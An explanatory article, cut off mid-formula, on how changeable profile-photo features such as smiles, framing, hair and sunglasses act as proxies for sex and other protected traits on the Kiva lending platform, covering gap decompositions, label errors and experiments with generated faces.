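# Proxy discrimination through features people can change: how style choices linked to protected traits affect who is favoured on a platform

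## What does it mean for a changeable feature to act as a proxy?

Proxy discrimination happens when decisions disadvantage a protected group because they rely on a feature linked to group membership. The usual example is using postcodes as a stand-in for race. On websites where people choose one another from profiles (lenders choosing borrowers, guests choosing hosts), the feature can be as minor as a smile in the profile photo.

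A woman and a man each ask for $800 on a lending site to stock a small grocery shop. They live in the same town, have the same experience and propose the same repayment schedule. Apart from their sex, they differ only in that she smiles in her photo and he doesn't. Lenders on the site tend to give more to people who smile, so her loan is funded first. Women on the site smile in their photos more often than men, so men as a group wait longer. If men smiled as often, this man would still wait longer than this woman, but elsewhere on the site smiling men would be funded before unsmiling women, so neither sex would wait longer overall.

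The pattern comes from Kiva, a non-profit platform through which individuals lend small sums to borrowers in more than 80 countries. In *Smiles in Profiles*, Athey, Karlan and colleagues (2026) found that 77% of the women's profiles there showed a smile, compared with 33% of the men's.

### The terms

Here, sex is the *protected trait*, a characteristic such as race, age, religion or disability for which the law or a platform's rules forbid unequal treatment. A *type feature* is something visible in a profile that its owner cannot change, or can change only with great difficulty, such as age or face shape. A *style feature* is something visible that its owner can change fairly easily, such as a smile, sunglasses or the framing of the photo. The *group gap* is the difference in average outcome between two groups, such as the average amount women raise per day minus the average amount men raise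 per day.

A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected trait, so decisions based on it also sort people by that trait. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys competing definitions and treats being a proxy as a matter of degree. On the Kiva figures, if half the borrowers were women, a borrower who smiled in their photo would have a 70% chance of being a woman, and one who didn't would have a 26% chance. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes judging a proxy by how many times more common the feature is inside the group than outside it. For smiling, that ratio is about 2.3. If the two groups were the same size, the ratio would have to be 19 for the feature to identify a member with 95% certainty. A smile is therefore a poor guide to any one borrower's sex, but the difference in how often women and men smile is large enough to affect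 group averages.

A feature can also carry information about a protected trait without affecting anyone. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) distinguish proxy capacity (the trait can be recovered from the feature) from proxy use (decisions actually depend on the feature). Software could probably predict skin colour from almost any set of face photos, but a system given those photos may not use that information. If nobody on a site cared about smiles, smiling could still help predict a protected trait, but it would do no harm there.

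### Three reasons why smiling women might do better

Lenders may react to the trait itself rather than to the smile. They may like lending to women, which economists call taste-based discrimination, or believe that women repay more reliably, which they call statistical discrimination. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) groups both as direct discrimination, meaning different treatment of people who match on everything else the chooser can see.

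Or lenders may want to fund women and use a smile as a sign that the borrower is a woman. This is the old sense of a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders and others refused services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. This kind of proxy use requires the trait to be hard to observe. Sex is usually visible in a portrait, so on photo sites this is more likely to happen with religion or ethnic origin, and even more likely when software has no direct access to the trait.

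Or lenders may like smiles, full stop, and women happen to supply more of them.

All three produce the same gap in a platform's data, but an experimenter can tell them apart by varying sex and smile separately. If choices change when the sex of the face changes and the smile stays the same, people are reacting to sex. The experimenter can then vary the smile while the sex is plainly visible. If the smile still helps, people like it for its own sake, but if it no longer helps, they had been using it as a sign of sex. Athey and colleagues ran a similar experiment with generated portraits that varied sex and smile independently, and participants favoured both women and smiles. This suggests that the Kiva case is a mixture of a reaction to sex and a liking for smiles.

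Lenders' preference for certain style features does not seem to help them pick borrowers who will repay. Athey and colleagues found that these features added nothing to predictions of repayment. A smile did change a computer model's estimate of how trustworthy a viewer would find the face, by roughly one standard deviation. But the model was trained on ratings by mostly white North American online workers, so its estimates are only indirect evidence of how Kiva lenders judge faces.

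Some legal scholars would not call the feature in the last situation a proxy. Weerts and colleagues describe a definition by Prince and Schwarcz under which a feature is a proxy only if its predictive power derives from its link with the trait. Their contrasting example is a hiring program that scores applicants' vocabulary. If education both widens vocabulary and weakens religious belief, the program will disadvantage believers, but vocabulary would predict qualifications just as well if religion did not exist. Under the narrow definition, this is some other form of indirect discrimination. Under the wider definition, vocabulary and the smile are both proxies, because the group is disadvantaged to the same degree whatever causes the correlation.

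A rule can also produce such a disadvantage with no individual preference behind it. Bohren and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school diploma for internal transfers. The rule treated Black and white workers with the same schooling identically, but it shut out Black workers who could do the jobs more often, because fewer of them had the diploma, which was irrelevant to the work.

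### Splitting the gap in two

Simple arithmetic separates the reaction to the trait from the effect of style. Suppose a borrower's expected daily takings are a base amount, plus a fixed sum for belonging to group A, plus another fixed sum for having the favoured style. Average within each group and subtract group B from group A. The base amount cancels, which leaves:

gap = direct part + return to style × (share of A with the style − share of B with the style)

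The *direct part* is the part of the gap that arises because choosers react to the type itself. The *return to style* is how much the favoured feature improves a person's outcome. The *style part* is the return to style multiplied by the difference between the groups in the share of people who have the feature. In the invented figures below, lenders give members of group A an extra $5 a day whatever their photo, and give anyone who smiles an extra $10.

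| | Share of A smiling | Share of B smiling | Direct part | Style part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style adds to the gap | 70% | 30% | $5 | $10 × 0.4 = $4 | $9 |
| Style offsets the gap | 30% | 70% | $5 | $10 × (−0.4) = −$4 | $1 |
| Style is unrelated to group | 50% | 50% | $5 | $10 × 0 = $0 | $5 |

In the bottom row, unsmiling people still lose $10 a day, but the loss falls equally on both groups. If the direct part in the top row were zero, a $4 gap would remain even though lenders ignored sex. If the return to a smile in the middle row were $20, the style part would be −$8 and group A would end up $3 behind, even though lenders prefer it.

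This is a simple case of what economists call a Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The simple case assumes that smiling has the same return for both groups. If the return is higher for women than for men, the size of the style part depends on which group's return is used. With real data, analysts often calculate the direct part as a remainder, so it also includes the effect of any style difference they failed to measure.

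An experiment can avoid the remainder. Bohren and colleagues asked hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs. The first set had distinctively white names and the work experience typical of white applicants. The second had Black names and the same experience. The third had Black names and the thinner experience that Black applicants would have built up, given how often employers had rejected them in an earlier study. Managers rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first. The name alone made a small and statistically insignificant difference, so nearly all of the gap came from the difference in experience. Work history is much harder to change than a photo, but the gap can be divided in the same way for either.

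### Why deleting the trait leaves the gap in place

To try to solve the problem, a platform's engineers might withhold sex from the software that ranks profiles, an approach researchers call blindness, or fairness through unawareness. In the top row of the table, with equal numbers in each group, smiling borrowers raise $12 a day more than unsmiling ones. Of this, $10 comes from the smile itself, and $2 arises because 70% of smiling borrowers belong to the favoured group, against 30% of unsmiling ones. A model given only smiles will therefore predict $12 a day more for a smiling borrower, and its average predictions for the two groups will differ by $12 × 0.4, or $4.80.

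The deletion removed most of the direct part of the original $9 gap but left the whole style part. The predicted effect of smiling now also includes a little of the lenders' preference for group A, which benefits smiling members of group B. Adding more inputs that differ between the groups moves the predicted gap back towards $9. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe the limiting case, in which some calculation g recovers the trait z from the other inputs x. Any rule f(x, z) that uses the trait is then equivalent to a rule f(x, g(x)) that does not take it as an input.

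Real inputs can come close to that limit. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme, leaving gender out of the inputs. They converted the essays, résumés, transcripts and letters into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text. A fairly simple model could predict gender from these embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man. Guessing scores 50%.) After the researchers neutralised names, pronouns and other explicit cues, the AUC was still 81.3%.

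Isley and colleagues then corrupted the admission scores, raising men's by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount, and trained a model on the result. They derived that the model's bias towards men equals the bias it would have had with clean scores, plus 2b times a measure of how much the inputs reveal about gender. That measure was 0.91, so nearly all of the added bias passed into the model, even though gender was never an input. With b at 2.5, on a scale from 4 to 20, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants. When the researchers instead scored each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant, the inputs revealed much less about gender (an AUC of 61.7%) and the measured bias was close to zero.

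Proxies are no easier to remove from photos. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to predict the perceived gender of people in two large image collections. In one collection, a classifier reached an AUC of 70.8% with the person entirely hidden behind a rectangle. Another reached 58% from the picture's average red, green and blue values, partly because many of the men were standing on grassy sports fields. That link between men and sports fields is specific to the collection and wouldn't carry over to profile portraits. A classifier using the positions of 17 points on the body reached 64.8%, and this signal might carry over, since people choose their pose when they have their picture taken.

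Hiding a protected trait from a model can also backfire when engineers require the model to close the gap between groups. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, with past hiring decisions based only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. The researchers trained a model to hire men and women at similar rates without access to their sex when it made decisions, and it did so by favouring longer hair. Some short-haired women lost offers they would otherwise have had, and some long-haired men gained them.

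### Proxies made of several features

Sometimes a single feature, or even one value of it, is enough to predict the trait. A measure of association averaged over all the feature's values can hide such a value. In 1994 US census records, Weerts and colleagues counted 19,716 people whose household relationship was "Husband", and 19,715 of them were male. The association between sex and the relationship field as a whole is only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, because other entries, such as "Not-in-family", include many people of both sexes.

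Other features act as proxies only in combination. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. Once the school has enough female graduates, neither having attended it nor being over a certain age reveals much about a person's sex, but anyone who meets both conditions is a man. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example from German credit data, in which no woman was both single and borrowing to buy a car. As the example is set up, neither fact alone settles an applicant's sex. One male applicant's approval is explained by those two facts together with his age, savings and loan period. This explanation does not include sex, but it can apply only to men.

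In photos on a lending site, sunglasses, an outdoor setting and a full-length shot might each be fairly common among women, yet the combination might appear mostly among men. Checking each feature separately would miss this. It is better to train a model to predict the protected trait from all the inputs at once. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures proxy strength by the AUC of such a model.

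### Degrees of changeability

The arithmetic is the same whether or not people can change the feature. Changeability matters because it allows the shares in the identity to change, much more easily for some style features than for others. Athey and colleagues distinguish style from type by how much effort a change takes, which requires some judgement calls, such as classing dark hair as style and baldness as type. They also acknowledge that a platform may choose not to recommend a change because the advice would be insensitive.

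Adding a smile takes only a moment and a new photo. Cutting long hair is also quick, but growing it back takes years. A man can shave off his beard in minutes and regrow it in weeks, but most women cannot grow one. For a Sikh man who keeps his beard as a religious duty, shaving it is a serious matter even though it takes little time.

The headscarf is physically the easiest of these to remove. It is also a much stronger proxy than a smile, but only when it is present. An Islamic headscarf in a photo makes the wearer's religion almost certain, while a bare head leaves it uncertain. A woman who wears a scarf because she likes the look can leave it off without giving up much, so for her it is a style feature. A woman who believes that her faith requires it would give up so much by removing it that the scarf belongs with her type. Their photos may look the same, and software that sorts profiles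 by what is visible cannot distinguish the two women.

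## Why do grooming, expression and framing differ between protected groups?

Few profile features are as closely tied to a group as the Islamic headscarf. Most are only more common in one group than another, and the difference varies with the site, the country and the counting method.

### How much a smile gives away

In Kiva borrowers' photos, 77% of women and 33% of men smile. Someone who guessed each borrower's sex from the smile alone, answering "woman" for a smile and "man" otherwise, would be right about 77% of the women and 67% of the men, or 72% of all borrowers if the two groups were equal in size. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For equal groups, the accuracy is always 50% plus half the difference between their rates, so a feature is a weak clue to sex unless the difference is large. Athey and colleagues also report that 22% of women and 26% of men used a body-shot,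 a photo in which the borrower's body fills much of the frame. Guessing from body-shots would be right only 52% of the time.

The difference in smiling is smaller elsewhere. In *The Science of Smiling in Photos*, the photo-rating company Photofeeler used its own data for 2026 and found no smile in 54% of men's dating photos and 35% of women's. In *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*, McDuff, Kodra and colleagues (2017) analysed webcam recordings of 1,862 people in five countries watching adverts at home. At least one smile appeared in 26.0% of the women's recordings and 19.7% of the men's.

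| Setting | Women smiling | Men smiling | Correct guesses of sex, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiva photos | 77% | 33% | 72% |
| Photofeeler dating photos | 65% | 46% | 60% |
| Webcam recordings by McDuff and colleagues | 26% | 20% | 53% |

People pose for a profile photo but not while watching an advert, which may explain why the webcam difference is the smallest. Men's and women's smiles also differ in strength. *Association of intensity and dominance of CEOs' smiles with corporate performance* scored the smiles of 409 company leaders and found that women's were stronger by about one standard deviation, though only 13 of the leaders were women. *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression*, which covered expressions of happiness, found that women's smiles were stronger by only about a sixth of a standard deviation.

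### Errors in the Kiva labels

Software assigned both the sex and the smile labels on Kiva, and its mistakes on one seem to be linked to its mistakes on the other. Athey and colleagues compared the software's labels with those of human annotators on a sample of 2,300 photos. The software had labelled 32% of the women as men, but under 1% of the men as women. About 71% of the sample were women, so at these error rates, 44 of every 100 photos that the software labelled male would show women.

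The software probably tended to mistake unsmiling women for men. If those 44 women smiled as often as the women it labelled correctly, 34 of them would be smiling. But it found only 33 smiles per 100 photos labelled male, including any from the 56 men. Such an error would not be surprising, because the software computes both the gender and smile labels from the same numerical summary of the face.

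The smile labels give similar evidence. The software missed 29% of the smiles that annotators saw, but it found smiles in 77% of women's photos. If it had missed women's smiles at the 29% rate, it could have found smiles in at most 71% of their photos, even if every woman had been smiling. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that it missed women's smiles less often. The error rates leave out about a third of the photos, in which the annotators couldn't decide whether the person was smiling. The sample was also stratified, not simply random, so its mix of women and men may differ from that of the whole site.

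The linked errors probably make the smile look like a better proxy for sex than it is. If the women mislabelled as men smiled at the same 33% rate as the men, then 63% of all women smiled, and guessing sex from the smile would be right 65% of the time instead of 72%. If the mislabelled women smiled even less than that, the true difference in smiling between women and men would be even smaller.

The sunglasses labels are much worse. Annotators found sunglasses in 1.3% of the sample, while the software detected them in 32% of the photos that had none. At those rates, about 97% of its sunglasses labels would be wrong. Athey and colleagues report that men on Kiva wear sunglasses more often than women, and young borrowers more often than old ones, but labels this inaccurate are weak evidence of who actually wears them. The sex difference has better support on Facebook. Cardon, Li and Shi, in *Displays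 of Status and Expressiveness in Professional Profile Pictures on LinkedIn*, cite an earlier study by Tifferet and Vilnai-Yavetz in which men wore dark glasses more often than women in their Facebook photos and smiled less.

### Social expectations about smiling

*The Contingent Smile* (LaFrance, Hecht and Paluck, 2003), the largest review of the subject, combined earlier studies and found that men tend to smile less than women, but that the size of the difference varies with age, culture and social role. The studies covered nearly 110,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why Mona Lisa smiles*. LaFrance told the newspaper that a woman who doesn't know what to do smiles, because she knows it won't be a mistake, while a man in the same position doesn't. Someone posing for strangers gets few cues about what to do, so they may well fall back on these defaults.

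Women are also under some pressure to look positive, according to McDuff and colleagues. In their recordings, men furrowed their brows more often than women (22.0% of recordings against 19.3%), which fits this explanation. But women more often raised their inner brows, a movement linked with fear and sadness, so pressure to look positive can't explain all the differences in expression. In *What Drives the Smile and the Tear*, Fischer and LaFrance also treat gender norms as one of several influences. Other researchers have proposed that women seek social connection more than men do, or that the differences in expression have evolutionary origins.

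Comparisons between countries suggest that culture could explain much of the sex difference in expression. McDuff and colleagues found a clear sex difference in smiling in Germany, Britain and the United States, but no statistically significant one in France or China. This comparison is rough because viewers in each country saw different adverts. In *Observed Shyness-Related Behavioral Responses to a Self-Presentation Speech Task*, Canadian girls smiled slightly more than Canadian boys while giving a short speech about themselves, but Chinese girls smiled less than Chinese boys. The variation in this sex difference between countries was only just statistically significant.

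A preference for smiles can sort people by national origin as well as by sex. Cardon and colleagues examined the LinkedIn photos of 900 people early in their careers in finance: 300 Americans, 300 Chinese people with English-language profiles and 300 with Chinese-language profiles. They rated expressiveness, which included smiling and tilting the head. American women and Chinese women with English-language profiles were the most expressive, followed closely by the other Chinese women and by American men. Both groups of Chinese men came last. If recruiters favoured expressive photos, Chinese men would lose out to American men.

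The social risk of smiling for a photo is harder to judge than the time or money it takes. Cardon and colleagues describe a study by Krys and others in which people in 44 cultures judged photographed faces, and in some of those cultures smiling people seemed less honest or less intelligent. A borrower from one of those cultures who smiles might appeal more to foreign lenders but look foolish to customers at home who see the same photo. The Chinese participants rated smiling faces as more honest and more intelligent, so fear of looking foolish is unlikely to be why Chinese men smile less on LinkedIn.

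Most users can easily follow advice to smile, but a disability can make this impossible. Some people with facial paralysis can't form a smile, and Parkinson's disease often reduces facial expression.

### Framing the photo

The direction of the sex difference is less certain for framing than for smiling. Haferkamp and colleagues (2012) studied social networking profiles and found that, as on Kiva, men were more likely than women to choose photos that show the body. Sabrina Eimler, one of the researchers, told International Business Times that users often try to conform to the roles and norms associated with their gender.

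Sczesny and Kaufmann (2018), in *Self-presentation in Online Professional Networks*, found the opposite in a laboratory. They photographed 61 students from the waist up, against a white wall and with neutral expressions, and asked each student to crop the picture for a professional profile. They then divided the height of the head by the height of everything visible from the top of the head down. A score of 1 means only the head is visible. Men averaged 0.58 and women 0.51, so men showed less of their bodies.

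Women's faces were slightly more prominent in the uncropped pictures, so the photographer did not cause this difference. Women and men also did not differ significantly in narcissism, satisfaction with the photo or the wish to look competent, so Sczesny and Kaufmann could not explain the difference by any of these. The sample was small and the result only just reached statistical significance, but it matches a long line of research on newspapers, magazines and television, which tend to show more of men's faces and more of women's bodies.

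The two findings may be compatible. Haferkamp and colleagues studied which photos people chose for social sites, where a man might pick one of himself on a mountain. The Swiss students could only crop a portrait, and they did so for employers. The same framing might therefore be more common among men on one site and among women on another.

Even the Kiva figures are unclear. Athey and colleagues report that body-shots make up 22% of women's photos and 26% of men's, but give 73.5% for all photos in their summary statistics. The overall rate should fall between the rates for women and men, so either the figures use different definitions or one of them is wrong. The gap between the sexes is only four percentage points, so we can't safely conclude that body-shots are more common among men.

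Cropping a photo is the easiest change to make if the original is sharp enough, but it can remove useful information from some borrowers' photos. Kiva recommends that the business appear in the background, and a shopkeeper who crops the picture to her face cuts out her shop.

### Hair and beards

How hard it is to change hair depends largely on its natural texture. A person with straight hair already meets a preference for straight hair, while someone with tightly coiled hair, which is most common among people of African descent, has to use heat or chemicals. Heat straightening lasts only until the hair gets wet. Chemical relaxers last longer, but new growth comes in coiled, so users typically repeat the treatment every couple of months to keep the look.

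Relaxers can burn the scalp and make hair break. The Sister Study, a long-running study of women's health in the United States, found more uterine cancer among women who frequently used chemical straighteners. This kind of study cannot show that the products caused the cancers, but the possible harm is far more serious than any risk in taking a new photo. Black women bear most of these burdens.

Shaving also affects groups differently. When men with tightly curled facial hair shave, the sharp tips of the cut hairs can curve back into the skin as they grow, causing painful, inflamed bumps and sometimes scars. This condition, pseudofolliculitis barbae, is much more common in Black men than in white men, and the most reliable remedy is to stop shaving. Some men can manage it with clippers that leave stubble, or pay for laser hair removal. But to meet a platform's preference for clean-shaven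 photos, men with the condition would have to accept pain or expense that most other men avoid.

Trimmers and better razors would help men whose skin reacts to shaving, but not the many Sikh, Muslim and Orthodox Jewish men who keep beards for religious reasons.

A list of style features can implicitly include religious dress. Athey and colleagues classify a partly visible forehead as a matter of style, but a headscarf or turban can cover part of the forehead just as a fringe can. Someone advised to uncover their forehead for a photo can easily pin back a fringe, but a turban wearer may have to choose between the advice and his faith.

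### Glasses, cameras and light

Glasses are linked to age because the lens of the eye stiffens as people get older, and most people begin to have trouble focusing on near objects in their forties. Wealth also matters among poor borrowers, because many people who need glasses have never had an eye test. Annotators found ordinary glasses in only about 3% of the Kiva sample.

Taking glasses off for a photo is usually easy, but it may be harder for someone who always wears them and wants customers to recognise her. Contact lenses are also a continuing expense. Some people wear dark glasses because of a disability. People with albinism are often very sensitive to light and may find daylight painful, so removing sunglasses for an outdoor photo can be far harder for them than for other people posing on a beach. Some blind people prefer to cover their eyes.

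The lighting in a photo may not reflect any choice by the person in it. A camera on automatic settings adjusts the picture towards a medium overall brightness. If a person with dark skin stands in front of a white wall or a bright window, the camera darkens the picture to compensate, and the details of the face disappear. For decades, makers of colour film made this problem worse by checking skin tones against photographs of white women. Newer phones handle dark skin better, but that doesn't help borrowers with old phones.

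A borrower can fix a dark photo for free by facing a window, if there is one and the photographer knows to use it. Otherwise the borrower needs a lamp, a better phone or a more skilled photographer, and a poor borrower may have none of these. A platform could correct the exposure itself, at no cost to the borrower.

Poor light may also distort the labels that researchers use to study style. Annotators placed 98.8% of the Kiva borrowers whose hair they could classify in the darkest of five hair-colour categories, but the software failed to label 28% of those borrowers as dark-haired. Glare and flash could plausibly explain this, and if they do, part of what Athey and colleagues measured as hair colour was lighting.

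## Do photo styles change who gets funded on Kiva?

On Kiva, borrowers who smile in their photos raise money faster than similar borrowers who don't, and borrowers whose bodies fill the photo raise it more slowly. Athey and colleagues found both patterns in ten years of lending records, then tested several features in two experiments with generated faces. The experiments give good evidence that people are more likely to choose someone who is smiling and less likely to choose someone wearing sunglasses. The size of these effects on Kiva is much less certain. Before any correction for wrong labels, estimates of how much a smile adds range from under $3 a day to more than $15.

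### What "funded" means on Kiva

To lend on Kiva, a visitor picks a borrower, contributes $25 or more, and gets the money back as the borrower repays. Lenders earn no interest, according to Kiva, although most borrowers pay interest to the local organisation that handles the loan, often a microfinance institution. The average repayment rate is about 96%. Kiva says a campaign has 30 days to raise money.

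Most borrowers already have the money by the time their photo goes online. Under this system, which Kiva (2022) calls pre-disbursal, the local partner pays out the loan, posts the borrower's profile within 30 days and uses the lenders' contributions to refill its own funds. If the campaign fails, the borrower keeps the money and still has to repay it, but the partner bears the cost and has less to lend to others. Borrowers in the United States are an exception, because Kiva pays them directly, and only after lenders have funded the whole loan.

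For most borrowers, an unpopular photo slows the campaign, and the delay mainly hurts the partner and its future customers. A partner that noticed which profiles fund slowly might put forward fewer borrowers with similar profiles. Athey and colleagues did not study whether this happens.

### The lending records

The records cover 420,908 campaigns from 2006 to 2016. The average campaign asked for $800 and took 13 days to raise it. Large loans take longer to fund regardless of the borrower's popularity, so the researchers used dollars raised per day as their main outcome. The average was $108, but a quarter of campaigns raised $25 a day or less and another quarter raised about $117 or more. The researchers capped the daily amount at $756 so that a few very fast campaigns would not dominate the results.

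They then ran the photos through image-recognition software. One program outlined bodies and objects. Another turned each face into a list of numbers and used those numbers to score facial features, which it had learned to do from more than 200,000 photos of celebrities. Together the programs scored about 140 features, from smiles and harsh lighting to cows and bottles. The researchers kept 55 after dropping features that appeared in fewer than one photo in 10,000 and near-duplicates such as frowning, which largely mirrored smiling. For most comparisons, they counted a feature as present if its score was above 0.5.

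A model that used only style features predicted funding fairly well, with a squared error 23% lower than that of a model that guessed the average for every campaign. But this doesn't show that lenders react to style, because a cow in the background, for example, suggests a farm loan, and lenders may have views on farm loans. Another comparison in the study apparently added all the photo features, type as well as style, to a model that already used the loan details. This reduced the remaining error by only about 6%.

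### Comparing similar borrowers

In a random sample of 45,000 campaigns, smiling borrowers raised $132 a day and unsmiling ones $115. Smiling borrowers are more often young and female, and differ in many other ways. Once Athey and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, the $17 gap fell to $7.

Their method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, combines two models. One predicts what each borrower would raise per day with a smile (m₁) and without one (m₀), given everything else in the records. The other predicts the chance that such a borrower smiles (e). If S is 1 for a smiling borrower and 0 for an unsmiling one, and Y is what the borrower actually raised per day, the estimated effect of a smile is the average over all borrowers of:

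m₁ − m₀ + S(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − S)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

The first two terms give the outcome model's predicted effect of smiling, and the others correct it using the amount each borrower actually raised. Suppose the model predicts that a shopkeeper would raise $110 a day with a smile and $100 without, and that a quarter of borrowers like her smile. She smiles and raises $114, which is $4 more than predicted. Because she stands in for four such borrowers, the formula multiplies the $4 by four, and her contribution to the average is $10 + $16 = $26. An unsmiling borrower with the same predictions who raised $97 would contribute $10 + $4 = $14. These individual figures mean little, but with enough borrowers the average is accurate if either of the two models is right.

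The estimates are also valid only if, among borrowers who match on everything in the records, those who smile don't differ in some other way that attracts lenders. The researchers controlled for the size of the loan, the week, the country, the business sector, the repayment schedule, the other features of the photo, the competing campaigns and the number of active lenders. Their list does not include the local partner or the wording of the profile. If a partner has a good photographer who gets people to smile, and also writes appealing descriptions, the estimated effect of smiling will include some of the effect of the writing. The researchers also had no data on which campaigns each lender saw. Kiva listed campaigns by date within each category, so they used the date and category as a rough guide. They call the estimates suggestive, and used them mainly to choose features for the experiments.

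The method also needs similar borrowers with and without the feature. Athey and colleagues found too few such borrowers for some features, including blurry photos and partly visible foreheads, so they left those features out.

### What a smile is worth

The study gives several estimates, which come from different samples and sometimes different prediction models. All are in dollars per day.

| Analysis | Smile | Body-shot | Sunglasses |
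|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the controls: full set | +15.54 | −21.27 | −7.42 |
| Check on the controls: reduced set | +14.16 | −21.43 | −7.54 |
| Starting point for the label correction | +12.26 | not given | −9.59 |
| Random sample of 45,000 campaigns | +7.3 | not given | not given |
| Year before the 2016 website redesign | +2.84 | not given | not given |
| Fifteen months after the redesign | +2.78 | not given | not given |

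The reduced set of controls leaves out features that the style itself might affect. For example, sunglasses hide bags under the eyes, so it makes little sense to compare people with and without sunglasses whose eye bags look the same. Dropping these controls made little difference.

The choice of period may matter much more. The estimate of $15.54 is 14% of average daily takings, while the estimates from around the redesign are under 3% of it. Athey and colleagues suggest that Kiva's users may have changed over time. If so, the smaller estimates are a better guide to how lenders behaved near the end of the records, and perhaps to how they behave now.

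In May 2016, Kiva stopped showing all borrowers in one list and sorted them into categories, which changed whom lenders saw side by side. The researchers also used this redesign to examine whether lenders read a smile as a sign of quality relative to the other borrowers on the page. If they did, the benefit of smiling might have changed after the redesign, but it hardly did. The researchers also found no clear tendency for smiling to help less in sectors and months where more borrowers smiled, although those estimates were noisy.

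The kind of smile may matter as well. Athey and colleagues trained software on 6,442 photos to tell genuine smiles from forced ones, then applied it to the sample of 45,000 campaigns. Smiles classed as genuine brought an extra $15.3 a day, while those classed as forced brought an extra $0.8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the software was barely better than guessing. Its average error on new photos, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.67, and always answering "50%" would give 0.69. It may have been detecting something easier to see than sincerity, such as how broad the smile was.

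Body-shots have the largest estimate, but it is unclear what the label measures. Its overall average of 0.735 is inconsistent with the much lower shares for women and men. Human annotators checked other labels but not this one.

### Correcting for wrong labels

The annotators' audit found that the software missed 29% of the smiles they saw and labelled 26% of the photos where they saw no smile as smiling. At these rates, about 62% of the photos labelled as smiling really show a smile, as do 19% of those labelled as unsmiling. The two groups therefore differ by 43 percentage points in actual smiling, not the 100 that perfect labels would give. If the errors were random, a difference of $12.26 between the labels would mean that a real smile was worth about $29.

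Athey and colleagues used a more elaborate correction, called simulation-extrapolation. They changed some of the labels at random, using the error rates from the audit, and estimated the effect again. They repeated this with more and more added error to see how the estimate changed. Then they fitted a curve to the results and extended it back to the point where the labels would have no errors.

| Added error, relative to the audit's rates | Smile | Sunglasses | Male |
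|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$12.26 | −$9.59 | −$9.94 |
| A quarter | +$8.75 | −$6.41 | −$4.92 |
| Half | +$6.31 | −$4.76 | −$1.00 |
| The same again | +$3.83 | −$2.90 | +$0.38 |
| Corrected estimate | +$34.77 | −$29.10 | −$49.99 |

The estimated effect of smiling shrinks steadily as the labels become less accurate. The corrected estimate of $35 is fairly close to the $29 from the simpler calculation, and both suggest that mislabelling makes the effect look a good deal smaller than it is.

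The correction for the male label is much less stable. The estimate changes sign as the error increases, and Athey and colleagues warn that the corrected figure is very sensitive. That figure is about −$50, five times the original −$9.94, while the simpler calculation gives about −$18. Both calculations also assume the errors are random, so neither corrects for the software's probable tendency to mistake unsmiling women for men.

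Nearly all of the sunglasses labels are wrong, so photos with the label are only about two percentage points more likely to show sunglasses than photos without it. If sunglasses alone caused the $7.42 difference between the two groups, wearing a pair would have to cost a borrower about $380 a day, on a site where the average borrower raises $108. Something else about the labelled photos, perhaps shadows around the eyes, probably explains most of the difference.

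It is also unclear how the researchers assigned this label. In one summary table, the software's highest sunglasses score is 0.043, so their cut-off of 0.5 would have left no photo with the label, but in another table 35% of campaigns have it. We can therefore learn almost nothing about sunglasses from the Kiva records, and the evidence against wearing them comes from an experiment.

### Two experiments with generated faces

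In the records, people who smile differ from people who don't in ways that no one has measured. An ideal comparison would use two photos of the same person that differ only in the smile. Athey and colleagues made such photos with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two programs trained against each other. One, the generator, produces images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator's images become more realistic as training goes on.

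The generator turns a list of numbers into a face, and small changes to the numbers produce small changes in the face. To add a smile, the researchers converted a stock photo into its list of numbers, shifted the numbers in the direction that makes faces smile, generated the new face and blended it into the original photo. For some features, nobody had published a suitable direction, so the researchers calculated one. They took a set of faces with the feature and a set without it, matched the two sets on other features, such as smiling, and subtracted the second set's average numbers from the first's. They used ordinary image editing to add sunglasses and make body-shots.

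For their 2021 experiment, the researchers made eight versions of each of 20 stock photos, covering every combination of smiling or not, body-shot or not, and male or female. They recruited 410 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and showed each of them six pairs of invented borrowers. In each pair, participants chose the campaign they would rather lend to. The two borrowers came from different stock photos, so a participant might compare a smiling woman with an unsmiling man who looked nothing like her. But each stock face appeared in several versions across the experiment, so the researchers could separate the effect of a smile from the appeal of the face.

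The 2024 experiment varied age, glasses, sunglasses and dark hair. Each of its 436 participants saw eight generated pairs and one pair of real Kiva borrowers. The researchers told participants that some profiles were real and promised to lend $10 to a real borrower the participant picked. This gave participants a reason to choose carefully, although they would not receive the repayments.

Athey and colleagues registered the 2021 experiment more than eight months after it ended, so the registration doesn't rule out that they chose their analysis after seeing the data. They registered the 2024 experiment two days before it began and attached an analysis plan. The public entry mentions age, glasses and hair, but not sunglasses. They planned for 400 participants and eight pairs each, slightly fewer than in the final experiment.

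### From choices to probabilities

To analyse the choices, the researchers used a conditional logit model. It gives each profile an appeal score, which is the sum of a fixed amount for the stock face and a coefficient for each feature that the profile has. A random element captures everything else that might sway a participant. If two profiles are identical except that one has a feature with coefficient b, the model's probability that a participant picks that profile is:

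eᵇ / (1 + eᵇ)

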